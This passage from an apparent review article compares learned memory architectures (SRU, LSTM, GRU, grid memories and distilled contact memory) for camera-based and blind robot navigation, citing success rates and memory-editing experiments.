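| LSTM with the new factor | 76.5% | 79.3% | 75.9% | 76.7% | 74.1% |
| Full SRU | 78.9% | 82.8% | 76.0% | 81.0% | 75.6% |

About four fifths of the overall gain comes from the stairs. In the other three environments, the full SRU beats the LSTM by less than 4 points on average, and by 5.7 in the mazes, where remembering dead ends should matter most. Yang and colleagues attribute the stair result to the many surfaces hidden from view on stairs. A robot on a staircase can't see the steps beneath its body, so it may mainly need accurate spatial memory of the last metre or two, rather than a map of a whole building.

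Two other choices mattered as much as the new unit. One was deep mutual learning, in which two networks train side by side, with a penalty on each for disagreeing with the other. The SRU's success rate was 15.4 points higher than the LSTM's with this technique, but only 3.9 points higher without it (65.7% against 61.8%). Yang and colleagues think the networks otherwise learn mostly order in time, because it is so much easier to learn than spatial alignment. The other choice was a set of attention layers that pick out the relevant parts of each image before it reaches the memory. Replacing them with simpler processing cut success from 78.9% to 50.5%, a bigger loss than going back to an LSTM.

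On a different simulated robot, the SRU agent reached 78.3% of its goals. An agent with an explicit map of its surroundings and a record of its recent path reached 60.4%, and one that received its last four observations reached 38.2%. With a two-minute time limit, the SRU agent succeeded more than 70% of the time on journeys of up to 120 m, while the mapping agent's success rate fell below 60% at 40 m.

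The mapping agent looped in a 30 m corridor because its map was local and its record covered only about the last 20 m. A program that kept everything would not have that weakness, so the comparison doesn't show that learned memory is better than a map.

Yang and colleagues also tried the SRU and the LSTM on a real robot in an office with blocked passages. In the one illustrated run of each, the SRU agent backed out of two dead ends and reached the goal, while the LSTM agent went back and forth between dead ends. The researchers didn't decode either agent's memory, and they write that it is still unclear what the SRU retains during navigation.

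### Does this conflict with the blind agent's LSTM?

The blind agent of Wijmans and colleagues had a plain LSTM, and its memory clearly held useful information about buildings. Yang and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by noting that the earlier finding involves only contact sensing and doesn't extend to images. The type of coordinates matters at least as much as the type of sensing. The blind agent's coordinates are measured from its starting point, so a wall's position stays fixed and the agent can store it once without updating it, much like remembering the labels in the landmark test.

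Yang and colleagues' robot has no such fixed frame. On flat ground, the goal's relative position is two numbers, but the robot's position and heading together take three, so the robot has to track its own heading before it can combine old and new views. The landmark test also exaggerates the difficulty, since its robot can move 2 m along each axis and face any direction after a single step. Giving a plain LSTM the robot's pose relative to the start, and having it output the landmarks' positions in that frame, would show how much of the difficulty this removes.

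A plain memory can hold rough spatial information even without a fixed frame. In *Supervising Recurrent Vision Transformers from Bottlenecked Context*, Weinzaepfel, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave networks a series of camera images and the egomotion between them, then had them estimate where a photograph from the explored area was taken, relative to the agent's current pose. After 200 steps, a GRU with a memory about the size of the blind agent's was accurate to within 2 m and 90° for 56% of the photographs, but to within 1 m and 10° for only 12%.

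A larger recurrent memory from the same laboratory, introduced in *Kinaema* (Sariyildiz, Weinzaepfel and colleagues, 2025), scored 63% and 21%. Weinzaepfel and colleagues kept its design but trained it to match the memory of a second network that could reread the whole history. The scores rose to 65% and 38%. The old training had therefore left much of the network's potential unused, though part of the gain may come from longer training sequences, up to 200 steps instead of 100.

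Even a network that is given its position may not learn to remember a maze's layout. In *Remember Where You Walk*, Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues (2026) trained simulated four-legged robots to explore mazes of 10 by 10 m. Every network received an estimate of its position in a fixed frame and was also trained to predict the maze's walls. Their own design stores information in a grid of 50 by 50 cells and changes only the cells within about half a metre of the robot. Its error in predicting the walls fell from 0.33 to 0.1 during an episode. The error hardly fell for an LSTM and an SRU, each with a memory of 1,000 numbers.

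The training is a likely cause. Lack of memory capacity can't explain this, because a maze of 5 by 5 squares has at most 60 wall segments, each present or absent. But each update covered only 20 steps per robot, well under a second of a 70-second episode. The grid retains old information automatically, because nothing changes a cell until the robot returns, whereas an LSTM has to learn to retain it, and such short stretches of experience provide little training signal for that.

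Yet all the networks explored about equally well, covering between 65% and 83% of the maze. As with the depth agent of 2019, good performance did not show that a network had formed a map. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) builds in the alignment differently, by shifting the whole memory to match the agent's own movement, so new observations are stored in the right place relative to old ones.

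The blind agent's result is therefore compatible with the failures of plain memory. Exact position removes the need to keep realigning old observations, and the agent's few, slowly changing inputs probably make the rest easier to learn. The large effect of the attention layers supports this explanation, since they reduce what each image adds to the memory. But nobody seems to have changed these conditions one at a time in the same agent.

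### A blind robot with a trained memory of contact

The closest successor to the blind agent is a four-legged robot that finds walls by walking into them. *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot, which has no camera or range sensor and has to detect contact from its joints, motors and motion sensors. In the mazes, one branch ends in a wall. The robot has to hit the wall, back out to the junction and take the other branch, in some mazes after a long detour.

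A teacher network was first trained with a map that showed only the walls the robot had touched and the ground it had covered. The teacher compressed this map into 32 numbers. A second network, with a GRU, then learned to produce the same 32 numbers from the robot's body sensors alone, and the robot chose its route using only those numbers and its current navigation readings. A GRU of the same size trained without the 32-number target escaped from 57% of the harder dead ends and went back into the blocked branch in 28% of episodes. With the target, the figures were 95% and 3%. On a real robot, success over 30 trials rose from 33% to 87%.

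In one of their comparisons, a teacher whose map showed every wall solved every maze, but its student chose the open branch only 81% of the time, compared with 100% for the student of the restricted teacher. The better-informed teacher based its decisions on walls the student could not sense. An agent may therefore learn more from being trained to reproduce what it could have discovered than to reproduce a full floor plan.

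Feng and colleagues also ran the kind of memory-editing test that is missing for the original blind agent. They placed robots in identical positions at the junction, with memories of different blocked branches. When they erased the 32 numbers, the robots chose correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance. When they swapped in the numbers from the opposite history, every robot walked into the branch that was actually blocked. The stored contact therefore controls the choice, at least in a network whose route memory must pass through those numbers by design.

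The memory doesn't last long. Accuracy at the junction fell to 65% when the robot had walked 12 m since the contact, and to chance at 16 m. The plain GRU was already at chance at 12 m. The simulated blind agent kept benefiting from a longer memory up to about 89 m of travel. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but one would expect the robot's memory to be shorter, because its memory network receives no position readings and has to infer the robot's movements from its legs.
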